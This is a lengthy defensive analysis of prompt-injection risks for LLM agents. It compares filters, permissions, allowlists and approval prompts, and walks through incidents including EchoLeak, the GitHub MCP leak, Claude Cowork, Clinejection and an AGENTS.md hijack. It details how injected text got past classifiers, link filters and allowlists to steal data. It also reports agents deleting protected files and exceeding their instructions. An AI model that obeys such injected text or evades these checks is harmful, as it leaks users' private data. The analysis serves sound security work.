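Approvals may be an unreliable defense because they depend on users checking each request. If users rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no ReplanInject attack would have succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approvals. But Trident issued about one approval request per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of its requests showed an attacker's call. A user who approved every request would therefore be right more than 90% of the time, which could make approving without checking a habit.

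Asking the user for more approvals can also let a system complete more tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, while Trident completed 64.4%. But in 90% of those FIDES runs, the planner had read free text derived from untrusted data, and from then on the user was the only safeguard. In Trident, a call that the user approves must still satisfy the root policy.

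Trident cost about ten times as much per AgentDojo run as the undefended agent with GPT-4.1, and its ReplanInject runs took 34 seconds on average. An extra ten cents and half a minute per ticket would matter little if an employee would otherwise have to handle the ticket.

### What has reached products

FIDES is the closest of these designs to ordinary use. Microsoft announced it in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and an optional feature that makes GitHub's MCP server label its results. The Copilot version doesn't yet cover every tool. CaMeL and Trident are available as research code.

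Microsoft's main example resembles the retailer's. A stranger opens a public issue in a software project and hides in it a request to read a file of secrets and post the contents. The framework lets the agent read the file but then treats the agent's context as private, so the policy blocks the agent from posting the contents in a public comment.

The defaults matter, though they worry me less than they would in a finished product. The framework treats any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted and public. If the retailer's developer connected the ticket system without a label, the framework would treat strangers' complaints as trusted text. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That seems clearly safer, even if it would annoy people trying the framework for the first time. Microsoft also acknowledges that one untrusted item makes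 the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that item from the context.

GitHub's server labels content from private projects as trusted, based on where the text is stored, not who wrote it. If an employee pasted a customer's ticket into a private project, the server would label the customer's words as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the code that passes them on, among the parts of a system that must be correct for any of its guarantees to hold.

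### A monitor at both ends

A simpler approach leaves the model's context alone and checks the model's inputs and outputs. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor of this kind on agents that manage files. (The October version corrects an August version, whose main claims Leong withdrew.) Software with a secret key signs each legitimate memory record, and the monitor discards any record without a valid signature before the model sees it. The monitor also checks each proposed deletion against a token, hidden from the model, that names the folder where the agent may delete files.

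Leong ran 1,350 trials with three models. In 750 of them the record was forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned, and the monitor rejected it every time. The models tried 83 times to delete a file outside the permitted folder, but no such file disappeared in any trial. In 34 of those attempts, the path went through a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it. A check that only compared folder names would have allowed all 34, so a deterministic control can still make the same mistake every time.

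The checks give the same verdict every time, so 750 rejections show that the code works as intended but are little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who searches for mistakes in it. These numbers are therefore not attack success rates. Testing did find one mistake in the code, which initially let the monitor accept a record dated ten minutes in the future. Leong works alone and has released no code or data with the paper, and nobody has independently repeated the tests.

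In another 42 trials, a legitimate program had signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted files in 31 of these trials. The signature was genuine and the folder was allowed, so the deletions passed the monitor's checks. Similarly, a platform could sign every ticket it fetches, but the signature would prove only that the text came through the ticket system.

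Leong's paper also contains a warning about measuring models that have no monitor. In 14,294 trials across 29 model endpoints, a planted record called for a clean-up while the agent's instructions were to preserve a certain folder. Leong scored the same trials in three ways:

| What counts as a failure | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A deletion call that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
| A deletion call that would remove the protected folder, including by deleting its parent | 12.9% |
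| Any deletion call | 20.2% |

Deleting the parent folder also destroys the protected one, which supports using the second rule, although Leong chose it after collecting the data and a rule fixed beforehand, as the first was, is normally preferable. A buyer who saw only the 1.21% would think the models about ten times safer than they appear under the second rule.

### Permitted acts and intended acts

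Origin and scope don't establish whether the user wanted the action. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list four requirements: actions must trace back to an authorised user's instruction, data must go only where it is allowed to go, tools must do only what they claim, and irrelevant persuasion must not affect the agent's judgement. They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the first two and neither of the others.

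They express the requirement on judgement as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the text the agent has to assess, and δ is material added to d that shouldn't affect the decision. No policy on tool calls can enforce this requirement, because a distorted judgement may lead to a call that the policy allows.

Suppose the retailer allows its agent to refund up to $20 for a late parcel. A customer whose parcel arrived on time writes an emotional ticket about a ruined birthday, and the reader wrongly reports that the parcel was late. The agent then refunds $20 to the right customer for the right order. CaMeL, FIDES and Trident could all allow this refund under sensible policies, and the customer doesn't have to write anything that looks like an injection.

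*The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems failed on much the same cases, including one where the user asks the agent to make a payment specified in a document. If an attacker has changed the document, the agent carries out the attack by doing what the user asked. In Trident's tests, when the user approved everything, attacks succeeded most often on tasks such as "do what Jane's email says", at rates of 13.9% to 27.8%.

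The retailer can narrow the gap by taking the important facts from sources that the customer can't edit. The carrier's tracking record can show whether the parcel was late, as Trident takes an account number from the vendor records and not from the email. That wouldn't help with a complaint about a broken vase, where the customer's word and photograph may be the only evidence.

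## What deployers can do with filters, permissions and approvals

A retailer that buys its model and orchestrator can still word the system prompt, mark untrusted text, filter messages, narrow the agent's permissions, limit outbound traffic and ask employees to approve actions. Prompt wording, text marking and most filters are meant to keep the model from following an attacker's instructions, and a persistent attacker can usually get past them. Permissions and traffic limits restrict what the model can do if it follows those instructions, but how well they work depends on how well the retailer knows its customers, data and recipients.

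### Wording and marks in the prompt

The simplest control is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to take instructions from tickets. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models from 2023 and found almost no benefit on GPT-3.5-Turbo. It probably helps more with current models, which providers train to rank instructions, but the model can still disregard it, and it does nothing for a subagent that never receives it.

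Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, proposed altering the untrusted text as well, so that the model can tell it apart from everything else. They call this spotlighting, and it has three forms:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

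In each case the system prompt explains the marking. The researchers planted instructions in 1,000 documents and counted how many the model followed. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting halved an attack success rate of about 60%, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding made weaker models worse at their task. The researchers advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the marker can write it into the document. The test was easy, since all the planted instructions were variations on a request to reply with a single keyword.

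Google DeepMind's engineers later tried a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. They report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, which made the model less likely to read it as an instruction. If so, the markers are less useful for showing the model where text came from than Hines and colleagues hoped, and an attacker could presumably search for wording that still works when its tokens are broken up.

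On a closed platform, the retailer may have no access to the step that puts the ticket into the prompt. It could still mark the text in its own ticket system before the orchestrator fetches it.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

An input filter is a classifier that scores how likely a message is to contain an attack. If the score exceeds a threshold, ordinary code blocks the message or sends it elsewhere. An output filter does the same with the model's reply or proposed action.

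In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, including four filters. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. In the main attack on agents, a language model wrote candidate injections, software ran each one against the defended agent, and a second model scored the outcome. The first model then revised the best candidates, and the search continued for up to 800 runs per scenario. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked, for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists the rate for one fixed template first, then the rate for the adaptive search.

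| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Input filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
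| Protect AI | Input filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Input filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which rely on optimised prompts or extra training. Data Sentinel tests whether incoming text makes a model forget a secret key. Attackers still got the model to do their task instead of its own with over 80% accuracy.

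The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor could have tested any filter against it and claimed perfect protection. The adaptive attack succeeded against the same model 75% of the time without a defence and between 49% and 81% of the time with one, depending on which of the four filters was used.

These experiments favour the attacker in one respect, because the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger writing to the retailer would not get. But three of the four filters are open models, so the stranger could practise on a private copy, and the median successful search against Gemini behind a filter took only 21 to 46 attempts. The spotlighting result is weaker evidence, because Nasr and colleagues describe the delimiting form, which spotlighting's inventors advised against. The models tested are also a year old,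 and newer ones resist injection better with or without a filter.

Filters did much better in tests from 2026 because those tests used fixed attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose models from 17 developers. On prompt injection, the commercial filter Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless messages. PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. An adaptive attacker beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios, but the results don't conflict, because the attacks in *BELLS-O* came from public collections that anyone building a filter could have studied, and none of them involved an agent.

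*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) found that three of five larger decision models caught 96–99% of a fixed set of attacks with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. It also found that when one guardrail's answer was cut off, the software treated the message as harmless, and overall detection fell to 55%.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that filters will always be vulnerable because they have to be fast, which makes them less capable than the model they protect. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the main model solves and the filter doesn't. This is plausible for adaptive attacks, but on the fixed attacks, small dedicated filters did better than every large general-purpose model, none of which caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models because Waibl and colleagues prompted them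 to look for harmful content, not injections.

### When one message in 10,000 is hostile

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean messages, and one message in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million messages, 100 are hostile and 999,900 are clean. The filter flags 95 of the hostile messages and 9,999 of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged message is hostile is therefore

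95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

or about one in 106. The filter is wrong about more than 99% of the messages it flags, although it judges 99% of all messages correctly. False alarms dominate because clean messages are so much more common, so lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more here than catching a few more attacks. At the rates in *BELLS-O*, about one flag in 34 would be a real attack with PIGuard, compared with one in 1,500 with Lakera Guard.

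For a retailer with 2,000 tickets a day, the 1% filter would flag about 20 clean tickets daily. A hostile ticket would arrive every five days, and the filter would miss one about every 100 days, assuming the attacker doesn't try again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 rewordings would give a 64% chance that at least one did. A theft also requires the model to follow the ticket's instructions, but an attacker who searches for wording will look for text that gets past the filter and that the model will follow.

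Real tickets may also trigger more false alarms than test messages do, because a customer might well write "please ignore my previous email and use the new address". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite filter flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of injections and 10.62% of those containing three, while some other filters flagged none. Small tests can also understate the false alarm rate. In the November study, none of the larger models flagged any of the 150 harmless messages, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%, or 48 tickets a day for this retailer.

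Whether 20 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what happens to flagged tickets. If the software deletes them, 20 customers a day get no answer. If an employee spends three minutes on each, the filter adds an hour of work a day. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. I think that's right for a filter that is the only defense, but too harsh for one that only decides which tickets a person handles.

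### Narrow permissions

A permission check allows or denies a proposed tool call. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent's task changes from one request to the next, so O'Reilly, in an article on action-level security, recommends attaching privileges to each action instead of to the whole agent.

In the article's example, a purchasing agent may approve an invoice only if the supplier is in an approved registry and the amount is at most $50,000. Amounts above $10,000 also need a person's approval. If an injected instruction leads the agent to try to approve $1.2 million, the check rejects the call without having to detect the injection. For this to work, the agent must state its action in fixed fields, such as supplier and amount. The check should also compare those fields with the company's own records.

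Deployers can also narrow the credential. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes "sealed" tools. The agent picks a tool and fills in a few parameters, while a separate program holds the password, makes the request and returns only the result. The agent never has the password and can't change where the request goes. Somebody has to define every tool in advance, so the agent can't improvise. A sealed tool will still carry out a harmful request that fits its definition. For example, a tool that looks up any order by number would be enough to carry out the request in the stranger's ticket.

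### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents that theft. Willison points out that a deployer can assemble the trifecta from tools that are each harmless alone, and that no tool's vendor can prevent this.

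Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Because Meta's last property includes any change, the rule also covers deletions and refunds, where no data leaves. Applied to the retailer's work, it gives these results:

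| Task | Untrusted text | Private data | Outside effects | Can the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the day's tickets for staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fill in quote forms on couriers' websites | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the night's orders to the warehouse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't read customers' delivery notes |
| Answer a late-parcel ticket from order records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
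| Pay refunds overnight from emailed complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule forbids the retailer's main goal, an agent that answers strangers from private records without an employee watching. It also rules out an unattended coding agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and publishes fixes. Meta concedes that the rule suits background tasks badly, because approval is disruptive or ineffective there. Meta does allow an agent to change configuration during a session, for example by researching on the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That wouldn't help a support agent, which has to reply after looking up the order. The origin-tracking designs avoid this problem by keeping the ticket's free text away from the model that plans the actions.

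Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe either. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, who called both frameworks helpful heuristics and said researchers had shown attacks that need only two of the properties. In the retailer's case, a ticket could corrupt the daily summary and lead an employee to make a bad decision. Meta's rule also counts properties per session, so a stranger's sentence saved to memory can enter a later session without being counted.

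### Limits on outbound traffic

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to restrict, because the agent stays useful without most of it. A network rule allows or blocks each request based on its destination, whatever the model was persuaded to do. OpenAI now offers this as a setting called Lockdown Mode. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that it limits the requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT but doesn't stop injected text from affecting an answer.

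Such rules fail when an approved route allows more than its approver intended. After files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Willison describes a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agent could email its own user without approval. Opening the email loaded external images, and the requests for those images could carry data. Allowlists also go out of date. Researchers paid about five dollars to re-register an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted, then used it to receive customer data from an agent.

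Strict lists of allowed destinations are awkward for agents that browse widely, and McKerchar warns that maintaining them for many agents takes real work. A support agent has few legitimate destinations, so its list can be short. The agent must still be able to reply to the customer, but the retailer can inspect the reply. Ordinary code could look up every order number and street address in a draft and hold the message if any of them belongs to someone else. This would catch a plain copy of another customer's history, but not one the model had reworded or encoded.

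### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and concluded that people pay less attention the more prompts they get. The acceptance rate alone can't establish this, because the correct rate depends on how many of the requests were harmless. A perfect reviewer would have approved 93% of them if 7% deserved refusal, and all of them if none did. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to include a request known to be dangerous and see whether they reject it.

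Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97% and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people guarding their own files may do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue.

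The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people still read when decisions are larger and less frequent, though these users may simply have disliked the plans. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, leaving users fewer to read.

The automatic reviewer is an output filter for actions, and it too makes errors. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

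The retailer's employees would be judging replies in plain English, which is easier than judging shell commands. But a polite message containing the wrong customer's order looks just like a correct one. If code can detect the mismatch, it may as well block the message without asking anyone. Approvals are better kept for decisions that code can't make, such as whether a photograph of a broken vase justifies a refund.

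### What the retailer knows and what it can't see

Only the retailer knows which data is sensitive and which recipients are legitimate, so it has to give its software that information. Anthropic's automatic reviewer lets the customer list trusted services, forbidden actions and exceptions. By default, it trusts only the code project the user is working on. Red Hat similarly argues that the architects of an agentic system, not the model's trainers, should decide how much to trust each source of data.

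On a closed platform, however, the retailer may never see the assembled prompt. It can't retrain the model and usually can't adjust the provider's filters. A remotely hosted tool can also change its behaviour after the retailer has approved it. Anthropic says that the virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork also kept out customers' security monitoring software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

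The retailer can test such a system from outside by sending itself a ticket that contains a harmless instruction and watching whether the agent follows it. If the agent does, the retailer won't know from this test whether the platform mislabelled the ticket or the model ignored a correct label, so it won't know which supplier is responsible.

### Settings for the support desk

The employee who asks the agent to work through the open tickets may be allowed to see every customer's orders. An agent that inherits this access can read them all too, so the limit on its access has to change with each ticket. The table shows what the retailer could set up, assuming 2,000 tickets a day.

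| Setting | Effect on the stranger's ticket | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A new session for each ticket, with a lookup tool that returns only that customer's orders | Stops the theft, because the agent can't read anyone else's history | Building the tool; questions about gifts and shared accounts go to staff |
| Replies go only to the ticket's author | Blocks the outside address, but not a leak in the reply | The agent can't copy in a courier |
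| Code checks replies for other customers' details | Catches plain copies | Some delayed replies |
| A filter sends flagged tickets to staff | Probably catches a familiar attack, but not a carefully adapted one | About an hour of work a day at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Staff approve every reply | Depends on whether they notice | Nearly 17 hours of work a day at 30 seconds each |

The lookup tool is the most worthwhile measure. It should take a ticket number from the software that starts the session, not from the model, and find the customer in the retailer's own records. It then works whatever label the platform puts on the ticket. It also works on Friday if a scheduled follow-up brings the stranger's line back as a user message, as long as that session is tied to the same ticket. A less obvious drawback of the separate sessions is that the agent can no longer detect that 40 customers are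 complaining about the same courier. The retailer could recover some of that ability by counting ticket categories in ordinary code.

The tool also has to verify who wrote the ticket. Email addresses are easy to forge, so a stranger could write in a customer's name and access that one customer's orders. Requiring customers to log in before the agent discusses an order would close this gap, but it would somewhat inconvenience people who checked out without an account.

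## What prompt injection incidents show about where the failure lay

A retailer can restrict its agent only where its suppliers allow it to, and published incidents vary a lot in how much a supplier's customer could have done to prevent them. In May and June 2025, researchers disclosed two data leaks about two weeks apart. The customer was the party best placed to prevent the first leak, but could have avoided the second only by not using the product.

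### GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent read and change them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic supplied both the model (Claude 4 Opus) and the orchestrator (Claude Desktop), GitHub supplied the tool, and the user was the deployer.

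The researchers posted a malicious issue in the user's public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the malicious issue, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request to the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary. The data came from a demonstration account, so the attack harmed nobody.

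The server worked as GitHub designed it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could open the private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. Invariant Labs says that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching the server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve or refuse each tool call. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow".

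Invariant Labs calls the injection relatively simple, so the model did worse than its maker intended. Newer Claude models resist such text much better, and this demonstration might well fail today. But the credential would still give access to every repository, so the next successful injection would expose just as much.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. Ordinary code compares each call with the earlier ones and stops the agent if the repository has changed. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a developer who wants to copy a fix from one project to another. The user could have achieved much the same by giving the server a token for only the public repository. Invariant Labs, which sells the alternative, considers such tokens too rigid.

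A similar problem appeared 14 months later in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden instructions could lead a coding agent to use the developer's permissions to access sensitive data. One tool lacked spotlighting, which might have helped the model ignore the instructions. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if spotlighting had failed.

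The second leak of 2025, EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the company's mail, files and chats. OpenAI supplied the model (GPT-4), Microsoft supplied the orchestrator, and Microsoft's business customers deployed Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs got data out by sending one email to an employee.

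The email was long and covered many common office topics, so that Copilot's search would probably retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked. Once the email was in its context, the model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it had access to into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image without a click, which sent the information to the attacker.

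Microsoft had several defences along this path:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from listed domains. One of those belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch a page from any address on request, so it passed the information on.
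- Copilot normally mentions the sources it used. The email told it not to mention this one.

The probabilistic classifier failed, but so did the link filter and the browser rule, which were deterministic. A deployer told that a product has a "hard" network control should therefore ask what can be done through the addresses it permits.

According to Ravia, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' parent company sold guardrails for this kind of problem, so it had an interest in making that claim, but Microsoft's response supports it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that customers didn't need to do anything because Microsoft had already fixed it. Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025,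 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, recommends better filtering, isolating prompts by scope and sandboxing the model's output. Isolation is the most interesting of these because it addresses what Ravia considers the core of the attack, that an outsider's email could make the model use the company's internal documents. An orchestrator that tracked who may read each piece of data, as FIDES does, would label any answer based on those documents as readable only by employees. It would also have to account for the easily overlooked fact that displaying an image can send a message.

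### Claude Cowork: the right address and the wrong account

Anthropic's leak through an approved domain resembles the last step of EchoLeak, but Anthropic has explained its fix in more detail. Anthropic supplies both the model and the orchestrator for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, and the customer chooses which folder the agent may use.

Anthropic expected Cowork's users to know less about commands than programmers do, so it didn't want to rely on them to approve each command. It ran the agent's code inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, where the code could access little besides the folder the user chose. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine could send traffic only to addresses on an allowlist, which had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork depends on Anthropic's API.

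Anthropic learned of the leak from a third party. The attack went as follows:

1. A malicious file ended up in the user's folder. It contained hidden instructions and an API key that the attacker controlled.
2. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and opened other files in the folder.
3. Claude sent those files to Anthropic's Files API, a service for uploading documents, and used the attacker's key to do it.
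4. A proxy, the program through which outgoing traffic passed, checked the destination. It found api.anthropic.com on the list and let the request through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The virtual machine's isolation held, and the attacker didn't steal any of the user's credentials. Keeping those credentials out of the machine was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't stop an attacker who supplied their own key. Anthropic says that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and that its custom proxy failed. The proxy correctly applied its rule, but the rule was too coarse because it checked where the files were going and not whose account would receive them.

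Anthropic would have struggled to stop this on its servers, where the files arrived, because the servers received a valid key and a request to store files in that key's account, which is what any customer's program sends. Anthropic says that from the server's side a Cowork request looks the same as one from any other API client. Even if Cowork had marked its own requests, the attacker's instructions could have had Claude send one without the mark, and the server would have treated it as an ordinary request.

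The missing information was available inside the virtual machine, because any request leaving it must have come from a Cowork session, and Cowork had given that session its own token. Anthropic therefore put a second proxy inside the machine to inspect traffic to the API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session's token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere, which would allow an indirect route much like the one through Teams.

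The repair covers only one address. If a company also allows a cloud storage service, an attacker could supply a key to an account there, and a rule based on destinations would again let the files through. As Anthropic remarked, each allowlist entry grants a capability. The retailer would face the same problem. Even if its support agent can't email strangers, it may still be able to reach the provider's API, so a stranger's ticket could ask it to upload the order histories to an account there. The lookup tool that returns only the ticket author's orders would limit what the agent could upload.

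Anthropic could build its check because it ran the API, issued the session token and wrote the software on the user's machine. On a third-party orchestrator, different companies do those jobs. The platform would have to inspect the traffic, and the provider would have to issue a token that the platform could tie to one session or at least one customer. Neither can do this well alone. A platform offering models from four providers might need four such checks, and a customer would have difficulty noticing if they were missing.

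Anthropic concludes that the model layer couldn't have helped, because there was nothing unusual for it to catch. That is convincing for the phishing exercise, in which the employee submitted the harmful prompt, but less so here, because Anthropic trains Claude to disregard instructions hidden in a document, and a stranger's API key beside them is a fairly strong sign that something was wrong. A better model might have refused. Anthropic is still right to put the boundary first, since the proxy's check works even if the model follows the injected instructions.

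### Cline: a stranger's title in the deployer's prompt

Most published cases are demonstrations, but the attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached users. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a separate agent to sort incoming issues on the project's GitHub repository. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the software that ran it as part of GitHub's automation. Cline's developers deployed the agent, wrote its prompt and chose its tools.

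In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, the researcher who found the flaw, traces it to a few lines of configuration. Cline let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent by opening an issue, allowed the agent to run commands, and inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt among Cline's instructions.

Training a model to distrust tool results helps little when a stranger's words arrive inside the deployer's prompt. Here the deployer made the same mistake the platform made when it pasted the late-parcel ticket into a user message. In a copy of the project, Claude ran the planted command in every test.

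The developers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, so the only secret the agent could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's API. But the agent could also write to a cache of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. Cline's nightly release job loaded files from the same cache and held the tokens for publishing new versions. An attacker could use the agent to plant altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to run them, and collect the tokens, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

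The agent therefore didn't need permission to publish anything, because writing somewhere that a more powerful program trusted was enough. A permission check on the agent's own credentials would have revealed little wrong.

GitHub also contributed, probably without considering agents. In November 2025 it began removing old cache entries as soon as a project exceeded its storage limit, rather than once a day. This let an attacker push out the genuine files and replace them within minutes.

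adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. It told him on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. In fact, someone had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking.

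The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. Cline's code editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code, although OpenClaw itself is legitimate software. The damage was probably modest for most people who installed the release. But it gave them an agent that can run commands on its host, with sandboxing off by default, and whoever held the token could have used it to install something much worse.

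The thief probably used the prompt injection, but this is not certain. adnanthekhan found signs that someone tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says the starting point is unclear. Cline's advisory establishes that the attacker had a stolen token, but not how they got it. Articles that describe 4,000 victims of prompt injection go a little beyond this evidence.

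Cline made its repairs in the deployment, where most of the mistakes were. It also moved npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which lets the package registry recognise an approved job and should make Cline less dependent on a long-lived token. Anthropic's software had a weakness too. In June, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported that the same Claude Code tool for GitHub could expose a project's secrets when it handled text from strangers. The tool could remove secrets from the environment of commands it started, but this didn't block every way they could leak. A deployer who followed Anthropic's setup more carefully than Cline did would still have faced some risk.

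### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security described an attack on a customer's computer in which the orchestrator gave an unknown author's text the same authority as the user's instructions. A coding agent started in the Downloads folder and loaded an AGENTS.md file from it. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* says the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with a step near the end to install a malicious package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

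Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder, but Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* says that a website can save one to a visitor's computer without a click. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads, and Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

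The failure rates that providers publish are much lower than this 90%, but they mostly concern text that arrives through a tool. Codex loads AGENTS.md at user level, so this attack had the same advantage as the relabelled text in He and colleagues' tests.

Forever says nobody can simply patch this away because it depends on how the tools are meant to work. That is true of the feature as a whole but too pessimistic about the Downloads folder. An orchestrator could refuse to load instruction files from there, or could load them as untrusted text. Common browsers also mark the files they download, and an orchestrator could check for that mark before giving a file the user's authority. The mark wouldn't help when a developer copies a project by other means, so a stranger's repository would remain a problem.

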